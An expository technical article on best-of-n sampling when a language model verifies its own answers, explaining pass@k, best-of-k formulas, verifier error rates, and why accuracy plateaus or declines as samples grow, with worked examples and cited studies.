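# Plateaus and declines in best-of-n accuracy when a model verifies its own samples

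## Best-of-n sampling with the model as its own verifier

A language model draws each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. Best-of-n sampling uses this variation by having the model answer a question n times, after which some procedure picks one as the final answer. The verifier, which scores, accepts or rejects the candidates, may be a set of unit tests for a computer program, a reward model (a network trained to output a quality score), or another language model. In self-verification, the model that wrote the answers also judges them. This requires no answer key or second system, but its success depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

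### One question, 200 answers

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) ran this procedure with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers. One problem is to find the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) with a + b + c = 300 and a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000. The answer is 601. Of the model's 200 solutions, only one reached 601. The other 199 gave fourteen different wrong answers, and 124 of those solutions answered 1.

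Zhao and colleagues then had the model check each solution fifty times. Each time, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors and gave a verdict on the final answer. A solution's score was the share of favourable verdicts. The only solution with the correct answer, 601, scored 0.98. The highest-scoring wrong answer, 6, which eleven solutions gave, scored 0.76, and the answer 1 scored 0.36. The system submits the highest-scoring answer, so it submitted 601. Majority voting, the usual comparison for such methods, would have submitted 1 because it was the most common answer.

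Zhao and colleagues chose this problem to show verification at its best. If just one of the eleven solutions ending in 6 had scored 0.99, the system would have submitted a wrong answer even though the pool contained the correct one. Evaluations therefore need separate measures of how often the model finds a correct answer and how often it recognises one.

### Pass@k: is a correct answer there?

The probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct goes by the name pass@k, or coverage. It is what a perfect selector would score. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. Generate a pool of N answers to a question, with N at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. Then

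pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero if b exceeds a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain only wrong ones. Suppose a pool holds ten answers, five of them correct, and k is 4. There are 210 ways to choose four answers out of ten and five ways to choose four wrong ones, so pass@4 is 205/210, or 97.6%.

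Chen and colleagues showed that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − c/N)^k, where c/N is the observed accuracy, is biased. Here it gives 93.8%. For k above 1 it is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so noise in the estimate of p raises the average estimated chance of failure.

For the AIME problem, with one correct answer in 200, the formula reduces to k/200, which gives 0.5% for one sample, 50% for 100, and 100% for all 200. The last figure is unreliable because when k equals N, the estimate for a single question can only be 0 or 1. It is right on average over many pools, but if the model's true chance of success on each sample were one in 200, a fresh batch of 200 answers would contain a correct one only about 63% of the time.

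A benchmark's pass@k must be calculated for each question first and then averaged. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The model's average success rate on a single try is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, pass@10 would be 96%. Calculating pass@10 from each problem's measured success rate and then averaging gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

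### Best-of-k accuracy: does the selector submit it?

Best-of-n accuracy (or best-of-k, when one draws k answers from a larger pool) is the probability that the one answer selected is correct. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k answers, rank them with the verifier, check the winner, and repeat many times. This is expensive and noisy. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, a paper on training a generator and a verifier from the same generated solutions, replaced the repetition with a formula. Sort the N answers in the pool by verifier score, from i = 0 at the top to i = N − 1 at the bottom, and let αᵢ be 1 if the answer in place i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

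best-of-k = [α₀·C(N − 1, k − 1) + α₁·C(N − 2, k − 1) + … + α₍N−k₎·C(k − 1, k − 1)] / C(N, k).

An answer wins a set of k exactly when the other k − 1 members all rank below it, and the answer in place i has N − i − 1 answers below it to choose from. The formula counts the sets that a correct answer wins. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate it with a pool of ten in which five answers are correct, again with k = 4:

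| Place i | Verifier score | Correct? | Sets of four it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | yes | 84 |
| 1 | 0.7 | no | 56 |
| 2 | 0.3 | yes | 35 |
| 3 | 0.3 | yes | 20 |
| 4 | 0.2 | no | 10 |
| 5 | 0.2 | yes | 4 |
| 6 | 0.1 | no | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | no | 0 |

A correct answer ranks highest in 84 + 35 + 20 + 4 = 143 of the 210 sets, so best-of-4 accuracy is 68.1%. A single random answer from this pool is correct half the time, and a perfect selector would reach the 97.6% computed above. The difference between those two figures, pass@n minus single-sample accuracy, is the headroom, which is the most that selection could add. Selecting by this ranking achieves 38% of the headroom, a fraction called the recovered share.

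The formula assumes that no two scores are equal, but two answers in the example both score 0.2. Swapping their order would raise the result from 68.1% to 71.0% without changing the verifier's judgments. Breaking ties at random fixes this, and is equivalent to replacing each α in a tied group with the group's average. Ties are a concern in self-verification because models often grade on a coarse scale.

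### Error rates and selection rules

A verifier that accepts or rejects answers can reject a correct one or accept a wrong one, so two rates are used to describe it. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the verifier in the table accepts every answer that scores above 0.25, it accepts three of the five correct answers and one of the five wrong ones, for a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%.

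Neither rate tells a user how far to trust an accepted answer. For that one needs the wrong share among accepted answers, which is 25% here, one in four. Some papers call this share a false positive rate too, but it has a different denominator, and the two can lie very far apart. Return to the AIME problem, suppose that every solution carries the score listed for its final answer, and accept everything above 0.5. The verifier then accepts 25 of the 199 wrong solutions, a false positive rate of 12.6%, along with the single correct one. The wrong share among accepted answers is 25 out of 26, or 96%. (Anyone going back to Zhao and colleagues should know that they define the terms the other way round when they compare prompts: their false positive is a correct solution that the model marks as wrong.)

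The model can use its judgments to choose a submission in two ways. Accept/reject selection submits an answer that the verifier accepted, chosen at random if there are several. Top-score selection submits the answer with the highest score. In the AIME example, top-score selection always finds 601, while accept/reject selection at a threshold of 0.5 finds it one time in 26. But if a wrong answer has the top score, top-score selection over the whole pool always fails, while accept/reject selection still has some chance of success. A verifier that accepts some wrong answers limits how accurate accept/reject selection can get, whereas top-score selection can become less accurate as n grows.

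Researchers implement accept/reject selection in different ways. Iyengar's selector abstains when the verifier accepts nothing, which counts as a failure. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, sample one answer at a time until the verifier accepts one, up to ten attempts, and otherwise keep the last. With independent samples, the first accepted answer is as likely to be correct as a random accepted one, so the two versions differ only in what happens when the verifier rejects every answer. Researchers also use different names. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, reserve "Best-of-N" for one procedure and call the other "Rejection Sampling".

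### How a model judges its own answers

The simplest form of self-verification is a yes/no verdict. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the model is shown a question and an answer it sampled, and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it assigns to "True" can serve as a score, so the same prompt works with either selection rule. Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated. With examples they became more informative, and for the largest models (52 billion parameters), answers scored above 50% were correct far more often than answers in general. More recent experiments usually let the model reason in writing before it gives a verdict. Lu and colleagues ask for such reasoning and then for one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Averaging many verdicts, as in the fifty checks per AIME solution, produces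 a fairly fine-grained score.

A model can also rate each solution directly. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model analyse a solution and then rate it from 1 to 10. In their mathematics prompt, 10 means certainly correct, 5 means uncertain and 1 means certainly incorrect. They tell the model to grade the final answer and give no credit for method, and then select the solution with the highest rating. With sixteen candidates and ten possible ratings, at least two candidates must tie, and if they tie for the highest rating, the choice depends on chance or the order of the list.

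The remaining form is comparison. Singh and colleagues show the model two solutions side by side and ask it to rate each, and the higher-rated one wins. Comparing all pairs among sixteen answers takes 120 calls to the model, so in practice people compare only some pairs. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, use comparisons only to settle near-ties between top-scoring solutions that disagree on the final answer. Comparisons rank answers but don't accept or reject them, so they suit top-score selection and have no true or false positive rate unless someone adds a threshold.

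### Coverage rises and selection stalls

A 2021 study already showed that a model can generate a correct answer but fail to select it. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs for each of 164 hand-written programming tasks from Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. One sample solved 37.7% of the tasks. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%, but on 77.5% of the tasks at least one of the 100 programs passed the unit tests. Ranking by the model's own probabilities therefore achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement. In a similar test with Codex, ranking by total rather than average log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random.

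*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) then measured the two curves over a much longer range. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to generate 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems and 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They tried three selectors: majority voting, the top score from a reward model called ArmoRM, and a majority vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. All three improved at first and levelled off at around 100 samples, while coverage continued to rise, passing 95%. For the smaller model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the selector that improved most raised accuracy only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

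Majority voting's plateau is unsurprising, since a rare correct answer does not change which answer is most common. The reward model's plateau is more informative, because a scorer could in principle pick out a single good answer among thousands, as Gemini did with 601. A verifier could not recognise a correct answer that was only a lucky guess, but Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers and found it sound in over 90% of cases, with little difference on problems the model seldom solved. They did no such check on MATH, so some doubt remains there. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that gets 0.27% of MATH problems right with one sample, reached 57% coverage with 10,000, which luck explains more easily than skill. Coverage at very large n probably overstates what a verifier that reads the reasoning could achieve, although lucky guesses would have to be very common to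 account for the 57-point gap between coverage and the reward model's accuracy.

None of these selectors was self-verification, since ArmoRM is a separate model and majority voting involves no judgment. Jain's later paper, *The Self-Verification Cliff*, reports the same kind of gap when a model chooses among its own answers. GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer among eight samples on 54.7% of 86 AIME problems but selected a correct one on only 41.9%.

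The gap raises two questions. The first is how much an observer can infer from the two curves about the verifier's errors, particularly its false positive rate. The second is how much of the gap a model can close using only its own judgment.

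## Why accepting wrong answers makes accuracy level off

Answering both questions requires a model of how a verifier's errors affect accuracy as n grows. The simplest case is accept/reject selection on a single question, because accuracy at each n then depends on only three numbers: the model's single-sample accuracy p on that question, the verifier's true positive rate τ and its false positive rate f.

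Suppose p is 0.2, τ is 0.9 and f is 0.3. Of every 100 answers the model samples, about 20 are correct, and the verifier accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 24 of the 80 wrong answers, so an accepted answer chosen at random is correct about 43% of the time (18 of 42). With 1,000 answers, both counts would be ten times larger and the proportion would be the same. Meanwhile, the chance that the pool contains a correct answer keeps growing with more samples, reaching 97% at sixteen.

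### The formula

Write N for the number of answers sampled, all of which the verifier checks. Let a = τp, the chance that a sampled answer is correct and the verifier accepts it (0.18 here). Let s = a + f(1 − p), the chance that the verifier accepts a sampled answer at all (0.42 here). The accuracy of accept/reject selection is then

S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, a/s, is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N answers. It rejects any one answer with probability 1 − s, and all N with probability (1 − s)^N.

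The two factors multiply because an accepted answer, whether the first or one picked at random, is correct with probability a/s, however many answers the verifier accepts. Iyengar makes the argument exact by giving each candidate a random arrival time u between 0 and 1. A candidate wins if it is correct, the verifier accepts it, and the verifier accepts nothing that arrived earlier. For a candidate arriving at time u, the probability of winning is a(1 − su)^(N−1). Averaging this over u and adding the results for all N candidates gives the formula. The same method works for pools of candidates from several models.

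The table gives the accuracy for p = 0.2 and τ = 0.9 at four false positive rates.

| N | pass@N | f = 0 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 32.8% | 32.6% | 32.0% | 28.4% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 54.8% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 38.0% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 79.6% | 77.6% | 70.6% | 42.3% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 92.3% | 80.3% | 42.9% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.6% | 81.8% | 42.9% |
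| no limit | 100% | 100% | 95.7% | 81.8% | 42.9% |

At a false positive rate of 0.3, going from eight samples to sixteen raises pass@N by fourteen points but accuracy by only about half a point.

### Where the ceiling lies

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and accuracy approaches its ceiling, a/s. The ceiling is easiest to understand in odds, the form used in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical report on combining unreliable problem-solvers. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by τ/f. In the example, the odds start at 0.2 to 0.8, or one to four. The verifier multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3, giving three to four, or a ceiling of 43%. At f = 0.05 the multiplier is 18 and the ceiling is 82%, and at f = 0.01 they are 90 and 96%.

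The starting odds matter as much as the multiplier. If the model gets a question right once in a hundred tries, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Even a seemingly excellent verifier, with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.01, can then reach at most 48% accuracy, although 500 samples have a 99% chance of including a correct answer. To reach 90%, the verifier could accept no more than about one wrong answer in a thousand.

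Real judges can be much laxer than the one in the worked example. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had given to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.8, which would put the ceiling at 31% on a question with p = 0.2. This figure is rough because both rates are averages over questions of very different difficulty. If a verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, the multiplier is 1 and the ceiling is p itself, so more sampling doesn't improve accuracy.

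Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already concluded that if unit tests let some wrong programs through, resampling cannot raise accuracy above an upper bound, however much compute is used. They also pointed out that many samples from a weak model can never match a strong model whose accuracy on a single try exceeds the precision of the weak model's accepted answers.

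Dorner and colleagues independently derive the same ceiling for a system that samples until the verifier accepts. They also show that this takes 1/s samples on average, which in the example is 2.4 samples at f = 0.3 and 5.3 at f = 0.01. The ceiling is this number multiplied by a, the chance that any given sample is both correct and accepted. A lax verifier therefore lowers accuracy by ending the search before the model has had much chance to produce a correct answer.

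Lu and colleagues use the ceiling to predict how much resampling will improve accuracy. They subtract the generator's single-sample accuracy from the verifier's precision and call the difference verifier gain, which is 23 points in the worked example. They tested the prediction by resampling with 144 pairings of generator and verifier drawn from twelve models. Verifier gain predicted the measured improvement, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, which makes sense because verifier gain describes the limit as attempts increase. The two may differ even with unlimited attempts, because precision pooled over a dataset gives more weight to questions on which the verifier accepts often, while resampling weights every question equally.

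### What extra samples change

Extra samples raise accuracy only by making it less likely that the verifier rejects every answer. Once it has accepted one, further sampling on that question does not help under this rule, because a second accepted answer is no more likely to be correct than the first. Iyengar used measured error rates to simulate stopping at the first accepted program on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. This gave about the same success as a fixed plan and used 5 to 25% less of the budget.

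Adding a second verifier can raise the accuracy ceiling, which drawing more samples cannot do. Suppose the system accepts an answer only if two verifiers both accept it, each with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and their errors are independent. By Aksu's rule, each verifier's acceptance triples the odds that the answer is correct, so the ceiling rises from 43% with one verifier to 69% with two. This gain depends heavily on independence, because a verifier that has accepted a wrong answer once will tend to accept it again.

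False acceptances do little harm while N is small. At N = 4, the columns for f = 0, 0.01 and 0.05 are within about three points of one another, although their ceilings differ by up to 18 points. Iyengar gives a general bound by comparing the real verifier with an imaginary one that treats correct answers identically but never accepts a wrong one. The two can lead to different submissions only if the real verifier accepts at least one wrong answer, and the chance of that is at most N·f·(1 − p). For N = 4 and f = 0.01, the bound is 3.2 points and the actual difference is 0.7. A trial with a handful of samples therefore gives little warning of the plateau. At f = 0.3, however, the harm is small only with one or two samples.

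### Rejecting correct answers

False negatives are often treated as the lesser problem. Stroebl and colleagues, discussing proof checkers, explain that if the checker rejects a correct solution, one can generate more until a correct one passes. This holds in the formula when the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0). Halving τ from 0.9 to 0.45 then lowers accuracy at 16 samples from 96% to 78%, but 32 samples bring it back to 95%, and the ceiling is still 100%.

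When f is above zero, the argument fails. The ceiling depends on the ratio τ/f, so halving the true positive rate lowers the ceiling as much as doubling the false positive rate. With f = 0.3, halving τ to 0.45 lowers the ceiling from 43% to 27%. When the verifier rejects correct answers, wrong ones make up a larger share of those it accepts, and more sampling adds both kinds in the same proportion.

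### Why this rule cannot produce a decline

Since (1 − s)^N only shrinks as N grows, S_N never falls, and therefore neither does its average over any fixed set of questions. If measured accuracy under accept/reject selection declines by more than sampling noise, one of the assumptions must be wrong. This argument does not apply to top-score selection, which the next section covers.

The curves in Stroebl and colleagues' paper bend downwards because they plot a reward that penalises wrong answers. A correct program earns 1, returning no program earns 0, and a wrong program that passes the tests incurs a penalty. With the penalty set to zero, the reward is the accuracy discussed here, and it does not bend down. In the worked example, the verifier accepts 18 correct answers for every 24 wrong ones, so accepting an answer raises the expected reward only if the penalty is below 0.75. Above that,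 every extra sample lowers the expected reward, and the best number of samples is zero. For a single question, the expected reward moves in only one direction as samples are added, so a peak at an intermediate number requires a mixture of easy and hard questions. In their experiments, with a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models.

### The two assumptions

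The formula counts a question as failed when the verifier rejects every answer. The first row of the table is therefore 18%, although the model alone would score 20%, because with one sample the verifier can lower accuracy by rejecting a correct answer but cannot raise it. Iyengar found a larger loss of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Filtering a single attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

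Suppose the system submits the last rejected answer instead of abstaining, as Lu and colleagues do. A rejected answer is correct with probability (p − a)/(1 − s), which is 3.4% in the example, so accuracy becomes

S_N + (1 − s)^N · (p − a)/(1 − s).

The curve now starts at p, or 20%. It reaches 29.6% at two samples and 38.4% at four, against 28.4% and 38.0% with abstention, and it approaches the same ceiling. The fallback matters when N is small or when the verifier is so strict that it often rejects every sample. Accuracy can also fall as N grows under this rule, because a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones has a ceiling below p. With p = 0.2, τ = 0.3 and f = 0.5, accuracy falls from 20% towards 13% with the fallback, whereas it rises from 6% towards the same 13% with abstention.

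The other assumption is that, for a given question, the candidates and their verdicts are independent. Separate calls to a model with the same prompt give independent answers, so repeated answers alone do not violate this assumption. In the AIME example, 124 of the 200 solutions answered 1, and f counts that answer each time it occurs. The formula fails when the verdicts on different candidates depend on one another. Suppose p and τ are unchanged, but all the wrong answers share one verdict, which is favourable 30% of the time. In 70% of cases the verifier accepts no wrong answer and the ceiling is 100%. In the other 30% it accepts all of them and the ceiling is 18%. The average ceiling is 76%, far above the formula's 43%, although the average false positive rate is still 0.3. Iyengar leaves such dependence out of the model, mentions duplicated and near-duplicated answers as a likely source,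 and warns that the resulting bias may be worst at large N.

### How quickly the curve flattens

On a single question, accuracy after N samples is below its ceiling by (a/s)(1 − s)^N, so each extra sample multiplies the gap by 1 − s. In the worked example, 1 − s is 0.58, so two more samples cut the gap to about a third.

How quickly accuracy levels off across a whole benchmark depends on the questions with the smallest s. Because s is a weighted average of τ and f, with weights p and 1 − p, it is never below the smaller of the two. If the verifier accepts at least one wrong answer in ten on every question, and correct answers at least as often, then each sample removes at least a tenth of the remaining distance to the final accuracy. After 44 samples, the benchmark's accuracy is within one percentage point of its final value. This is true even if the model almost never solves some of the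 questions, since on those the verifier soon accepts a wrong answer and the search ends. Iyengar states the general result that the curve flattens exponentially fast if f stays above some positive minimum on every question.

Accuracy can level off much more slowly if f is close to zero on some questions. For a question with f = 0, τ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, the first accepted answer takes about 1,100 samples on average, but it is always correct. Such questions keep raising average accuracy long after the others have settled. In Iyengar's version, if the share of questions with a false positive rate below x shrinks at least as fast as x^α as x approaches zero, then the remaining distance to the plateau is at most of the order of N^(−α). With α = 1/2, halving that bound takes four times as many samples. The true curve may settle sooner, because an easy question has a large s whatever its f. Where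 f is exactly zero, as with a sound proof checker, there is no plateau below 100%, and accuracy follows the coverage curve with p replaced by τp.

### Simulated verifiers and a real vote

Iyengar compared these curves with data by reusing the Llama-3 answers to MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had sampled. Accuracy under accept/reject selection levels off well below coverage, at the level the formula predicts. The answers and their correctness labels are real, but the verifier was a program that accepted or rejected each answer at random, at rates Iyengar had chosen. The agreement therefore confirms the algebra on a realistic mix of easy and hard problems, but does not show whether an actual verifier errs in this pattern.

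The model built on the formula had a smaller advantage over a power law when the verdicts came from real tests than when the verifier was simulated. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs against the public tests, used as the verifier, and the full tests, used as the ground truth. Using 8 to 64 samples per problem, the model predicted accuracy at sample sizes up to 8,192 with an average error of 2.1 points. A power law fitted to the early part of the curve had an average error of 2.8 points. With a simulated verifier and 32 samples, the errors were 1.9 points for the model and 7.6 for the power law.

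The same figure in Iyengar's paper includes one real selector on MATH, a majority vote, whose accuracy levels off near 43% while coverage rises to 98%. This is close to the 43% in the worked example by coincidence, and the mechanism is different. A vote does not accept or reject individual answers, so it has no false positive rate in the sense used here. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that a large enough vote returns the model's most common answer. On each question, the vote is therefore almost always right or almost always wrong, whereas the accuracy of accept/reject selection settles at a/s, which can lie anywhere in between. A plateau at 43% in the averaged curve looks the same whether a vote picks the right answer on 43% of the questions or a verifier's accepted answers are correct 43% of the time on every question.

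## Why accuracy can fall when wrong answers get the highest scores

Under accept/reject selection, accuracy can level off but not fall. Under top-score selection, which submits the highest-scoring answer, extra samples can lower accuracy. With one sample, the submitted answer can come from anywhere in the range of scores. With 100 samples, it usually comes from the top-scoring 2% of the answers the model would give to that question, and with 1,000 samples, from the top 0.2%. As n grows, accuracy comes to depend only on the fraction of correct answers in an ever smaller top-scoring group. If most answers in that group are wrong, accuracy falls, even when the verifier ranks answers well in general.

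### A verifier with three scores

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the verifier gives each answer a high, medium or low score. Of the correct answers, 1% score high, 80% medium and 19% low. Of the wrong answers, 5% score high, 15% medium and 80% low. The wrong answers with high scores might be polished solutions with one false step, which the verifier rates above correct but untidy ones. For 1,000 answers, the expected counts are as follows.

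| Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 35 | 7.9% |
| Medium | 240 | 105 | 69.6% |
| Low | 57 | 560 | 9.2% |

Iyengar gives an exact formula for top-score selection with a limited number of score levels. Let R_b be the share of all answers that score at level b or lower, and let c_b be the share of answers at level b that are correct. The best of N scores is at level b if all N answers are at that level or lower, but not all of them are lower. This has probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N. With ties broken at random, the submitted answer is then correct with probability c_b, so

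accuracy = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) · c_b.

In the example, R is 0.617 for low, 0.962 for medium and 1 for high. The table shows the level of the best score and the resulting accuracy.

| N | pass@N | Best score is low | Best score is medium | Best score is high | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 61.7% | 34.5% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 38.1% | 54.5% | 7.5% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 14.5% | 71.2% | 14.4% | 52.0% |
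| 8 | 94.2% | 2.1% | 71.2% | 26.6% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 0.0% | 53.8% | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| 32 | >99.9% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 25.7% |
| 64 | >99.9% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 91.6% | 13.1% |
| no limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7.9% |

Accuracy rises at first because medium-scoring answers, which are mostly correct, replace low-scoring ones. It peaks at 53% with six samples. After that, extra samples mainly raise the chance of selecting a high-scoring answer, and about twelve in thirteen of those are wrong. With 27 or more samples, the system does worse than if it submitted a single random answer, even though the pool almost certainly contains a correct one.

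The verifier in this example is fairly good by the usual measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Its AUROC is 0.79, with ties counted as half. The same scores also work well with accept/reject selection. If the system accepts every answer with a medium or high score, the true positive rate is 81% and the false positive rate is 20%. Accuracy is then 62% at eight samples and approaches a ceiling of 63%. Top-score selection does worse because it always picks a high-scoring answer over a medium-scoring one, even though medium-scoring answers are more likely to be correct in this example.

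When fewer wrong answers get high scores, the decline takes more samples to appear. Suppose that only 0.1% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones score high, and that the other answers that used to score high now score medium. Accuracy then peaks at 61% with about ten samples and is still 61% at sixteen, so anyone who stopped there would see a plateau. It falls to 52% at 64 samples and 13% at 640.

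### From the ROC curve to the accuracy curve

Most verifiers have more than three score levels, and the ROC curve covers the general case. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the score threshold for accepting an answer is lowered step by step. In the example, accepting only high scores gives a false positive rate of 0.05 and a true positive rate of 0.01. Accepting medium scores as well raises these to 0.20 and 0.81, and accepting everything raises both to 1. Straight lines between these points represent random tie-breaking.

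The slope of the curve over any band of scores is the share of all correct answers that fall in that band divided by the share of all wrong answers that do. A score in that band multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by this slope, just as acceptance multiplies them by τ/f. In the example, the slopes are 0.2 for high scores, 5.3 for medium and 0.24 for low. With starting odds of three to seven, a medium score raises the chance that an answer is correct to 70%, while a high score lowers it to 8%.

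Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a given question, the accuracy of top-score selection depends only on this curve and on the single-sample accuracy p. Write T(F) for the true positive rate at false positive rate F, and let

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

This is the probability that a random answer scores below the threshold whose false positive rate is F. For N of at least 2,

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

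The formula subtracts from 1 the probability that the submitted answer is wrong. Each of the N answers is wrong with probability 1 − p. For a random wrong answer, F is the share of wrong answers that outscore it, and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each other answer scores lower with probability ψ(F), so the wrong answer beats all N − 1 others with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Averaging this over F and multiplying by N(1 − p) gives the probability that the submitted answer is wrong. For a perfect verifier, T(F) is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is pass@N.

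Different parts of the curve matter at different N. With two samples, the gain over a single answer is p(1 − p)(2 · AUROC − 1), or 12 points in the example, so only the total area under the curve counts. With many samples, ψ(F)^(N−1) is close to zero unless F is close to zero, so only the start of the curve counts. If the curve starts at the origin with slope T′(0), accuracy tends to

T′(0)·p / (T′(0)·p + 1 − p).

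This limit has the same formula as the ceiling of accept/reject selection, with T′(0) in place of the ratio τ/f. In the example, T′(0) is 0.2, which gives the 7.9% in the last row of the table. If the verifier scores some of the correct answers above every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and accuracy tends to 100%. Accept/reject selection approaches the same limits as its threshold rises, and when the curve is concave, it needs no more samples on average than best-of-n.

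The AUROC therefore determines how much a second sample adds, but not the limit as N grows. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no amount of data at small N determines this limit without some knowledge of the curve's shape.

With a coarse scoring scale, drawing more samples eventually stops making the selection stricter. If a model rates answers from 1 to 10, as in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, then with enough samples some answer gets a 10, and accuracy settles at the share of correct answers among those rated 10. Averaging many verdicts separates the tied answers, which helps if the finer differences in score reflect correctness and can hurt if they don't.

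Accuracy within a thin slice of the highest scores is also hard to measure. Iyengar used the score-level formula to forecast top-score accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model had scored attempted bug fixes. Using two to six attempts per bug to forecast accuracy at up to sixteen, the formula had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple power law. The formula is exact when the score distributions are known, but a handful of attempts contains very few answers with scores near the top of the range.

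### Why a concave curve rules out a decline

An ROC curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right. Moving right means lowering the threshold, so if the curve is concave, a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy never falls as N grows when the curve is concave.

Suppose the system holds N answers and the model produces one more. If the new answer scores lower than the current best, the system submits the same answer as before. If it scores higher, the system submits it instead, and because the curve is concave, the new answer is at least as likely to be correct. The extra answer therefore doesn't lower expected accuracy.

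Therefore, if accuracy on a question falls, the ROC curve for that question is not concave, meaning that over some range of scores, a higher score goes with a lower chance of being correct. Average accuracy on a benchmark can fall only if accuracy falls on at least one question, so a falling benchmark curve proves that the ROC curve is non-concave for at least one question, but does not show which ones or how many. The proof assumes independent samples and a score that depends only on the answer, so it does not cover tournaments in which an answer's rating depends on its opponents. A measured fall must also be larger than sampling noise to count as evidence of non-concavity.

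A non-concave curve does not always make accuracy fall. If the curve is non-concave only in the middle of the score range, accuracy may only rise more slowly. But if the highest-scoring answers are less likely to be correct than those scoring just below them, as in the three-level example, accuracy must eventually decline towards its limit.

Wrong answers can get the highest scores without any special class of deceptive answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The AUROC is 0.71. Because the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, most of the very high and very low scores belong to wrong answers. Above 1.8, a higher score makes an answer less likely to be correct, and above about 3.5, the score is evidence that the answer is wrong. As N grows, accuracy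 tends to zero, whereas it would tend to 100% if the standard deviations were equal.

The condition applies to each question separately, but evaluations often report one ROC curve for a whole benchmark. Pooling can overstate how well a verifier chooses between answers to the same question, because giving higher scores on easier questions also improves the pooled curve. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 for the pooled scores but 0.75 within individual tasks. Accuracy can therefore decline even when the pooled curve is concave.

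### Measured declines

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, gives an early example. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters to solve GSM8K problems and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, then trained a verifier of the same size, starting from the generator's weights, to predict the labels. On test problems, picking the solution with the highest score became more accurate up to 400 samples and less accurate beyond that.

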